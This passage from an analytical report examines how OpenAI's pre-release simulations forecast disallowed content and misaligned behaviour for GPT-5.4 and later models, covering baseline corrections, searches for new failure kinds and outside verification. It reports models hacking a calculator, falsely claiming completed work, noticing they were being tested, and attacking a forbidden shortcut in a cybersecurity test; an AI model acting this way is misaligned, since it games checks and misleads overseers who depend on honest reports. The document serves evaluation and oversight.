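The combined forecast multiplies the previous model's rate in use by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the previous model's. If the environment distorts both simulations by the same factor, the distortion cancels. For harassment, GPT-5.2's rate in use was 56.0 per 100,000, and the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. The combined forecast for GPT-5.4 would therefore have been 54.4, closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the simulation alone. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content, the combined forecast would have had a typical error of about 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the simulation and 1.6 for the previous rate. The combined forecast was calculated after the outcomes were known, so this result is only a reason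 to register it in advance next time.

Williams and colleagues also predicted direction by comparing two simulations, which may explain why they did better at direction than at rates.

### How corrections changed the results

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. They say this was before the release, although their time window implies a release on 5 March. The difference matters little, because the traffic they planned to measure began on 12 March. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they made the new forecasts after the release but before seeing the results.

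Once they had seen the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the baselines and corrected them.

| Stage | p-value against previous rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Since GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, the mistake made the previous-rate baseline look much worse than it was. Correcting it caused the entire change in average loss against that baseline between the last two rows.

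The researchers had also made a programming error in the estimates from Challenging Prompts, and fixing it made that baseline stronger. The simulation still had a lower loss on six of the nine kinds of failure. Of the 512 ways to assign signs to the nine differences in loss, 24 favour the simulation at least as much as the real signs did, which gives p = 0.047. This is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the researchers say the result should not count as confirmation because they settled the final analysis after seeing the outcomes.

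Both corrections went against OpenAI's own method, so they don't suggest that anyone was looking for a favourable answer. They show how much ordinary mistakes can affect a registered result. The researchers might have avoided the problem if they had registered the code and data behind the baselines and asked someone else to check them first.

The simulation's win over Challenging Prompts is also weaker evidence for simulation than it seems. On the same nine kinds of failure, the previous-rate baseline, which assumes that nothing will change, beats Challenging Prompts by about 95% of the simulation's margin. Challenging Prompts did especially badly on non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 had a perfect test result and the fitted line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the rate in use was 11.4.

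### Looking for new kinds of failure

A developer can score forecasts only for failures that it already tracks. To test the third hypothesis, Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.4's real traffic for kinds of misaligned behaviour they weren't already tracking, and found none.

To determine what this rules out, the researchers assumed that their search would find any new kind of behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They then looked for the lowest rate at which a behaviour would almost certainly occur that often. At a rate of 0.00286%, a behaviour should occur about 20 times in about 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of behaviour, so the chance that at least one would occur fewer than ten times is at most 10 × 0.5%, or 5%.

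The result depends mostly on the assumption that the search detects every case. If the search misses a whole kind of behaviour because nothing about it looks suspicious, the result sets no limit on that behaviour's rate. If the search detects only one case in five and needs ten detections to identify a pattern, the threshold rises fivefold, to about 0.014%.

The only evidence that such a search works is the retrospective audit of GPT-5.1, which would have caught calculator hacking before release. But the simulation of GPT-5.4 contained only about three cases of the same behaviour in 200,000 conversations, instead of about 70. If GPT-5.4 had been the first model to behave this way, an audit that needed ten examples would have missed the behaviour before release, though it could have found nearly 250 examples afterwards. Even with a perfect simulation, the smaller sample before release would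 raise the detection threshold to about 0.01%, so some new behaviours would be detectable only in use.

### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

OpenAI still publishes forecasts, but it has released less information about how accurate they were. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it estimated the model's rates of disallowed content. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) said OpenAI had since changed its simulation too much to compare those estimates fairly with GPT-5.5's rates in use. OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks in future.

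When a developer improves its graders or sampling rules, it may no longer be able to check old forecasts. It can avoid this by keeping the old versions and running them once more on the new traffic. The extra work would be a much smaller drawback than leaving a published forecast unchecked.

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol are specific enough to check. It predicted that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. It also predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that disallowed responses about mental health would fall by about 40%. Among misaligned behaviours, it expected concealed uncertainty to fall by 10% and false claims of completed work by about 30%.

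OpenAI singled out these four changes because each passed a significance test at the 10% level. With 20 kinds of failure, up to two would be expected to pass by chance, and the company says it didn't correct for this. The harassment figure is far below the 63 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI changed its methods in between, so readers can't tell how much of the difference is due to the model.

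When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error for disallowed content was only 1.2, and chance could explain most of the gaps. The result is good, but the comparison tests the simulated environment rather than a forecast for a new model.

The closest thing to a later check is OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour in internal coding work rose about as much as the simulation had suggested. However, OpenAI gives no figures for the rise in monitored use. Some of the simulation's prefixes also came from employees' work with a nearly finished version of the same model, so the simulation already included some of the traffic it was meant to predict.

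OpenAI reported 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra in simulated coding tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because there were so few flags, the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 30% to 69%, treating the two counts as independent. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI found a similar fall when it left out the tasks where either model did this, but only a count from real use can show whether the forecast was right. The safety and alignment sections of the report on Astra don't cover how the July forecasts for GPT-5.6 turned out.

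Even an accurate forecast for these coding tasks would not apply to other work. GPT-5.6 Sol received a serious flag on 0.135% of the coding tasks. OpenAI also gave it some of the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark, without the usual safeguards and with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby. At its highest reasoning setting, the model attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI built that test after cybersecurity problems of the same kind led to an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

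### Who can verify the figures

Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's work on GPT-5.4. The registry records what the researchers predicted and when, and the published rates are detailed enough for anyone to recalculate the scores. Readers can use both to confirm that the copying mistake explains why the result against the previous-rate baseline changed.

People outside OpenAI cannot check the failure counts, because the conversations are private and, for misaligned behaviour, the graders also read the model's private reasoning. Outsiders also have to trust the claim that the team had not seen the outcomes when it revised its forecasts in April. OpenAI routinely monitors disallowed content after a launch, so other employees may already have seen similar figures. Outsiders can make their own forecasts from public conversations such as WildChat, but they still need OpenAI to tell them the failure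 rates in use.

An independent auditor with access to the traffic could close most of this gap. The auditor would keep a copy of the forecasts and graders from before the release, draw its own random sample of traffic afterwards, and run the graders on that sample. It should also have people read some of the replies, including ones the graders passed, because rerunning a faulty grader only repeats its mistakes.

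A business that builds a product on the model can check the failure rate in its own use, which OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT leave out, from its own records. But a business with 100,000 replies and a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 should expect 4 to 17 failures even if the forecast is exactly right. It could usually detect an error in the forecast only if the real rate was at least about double the predicted one.
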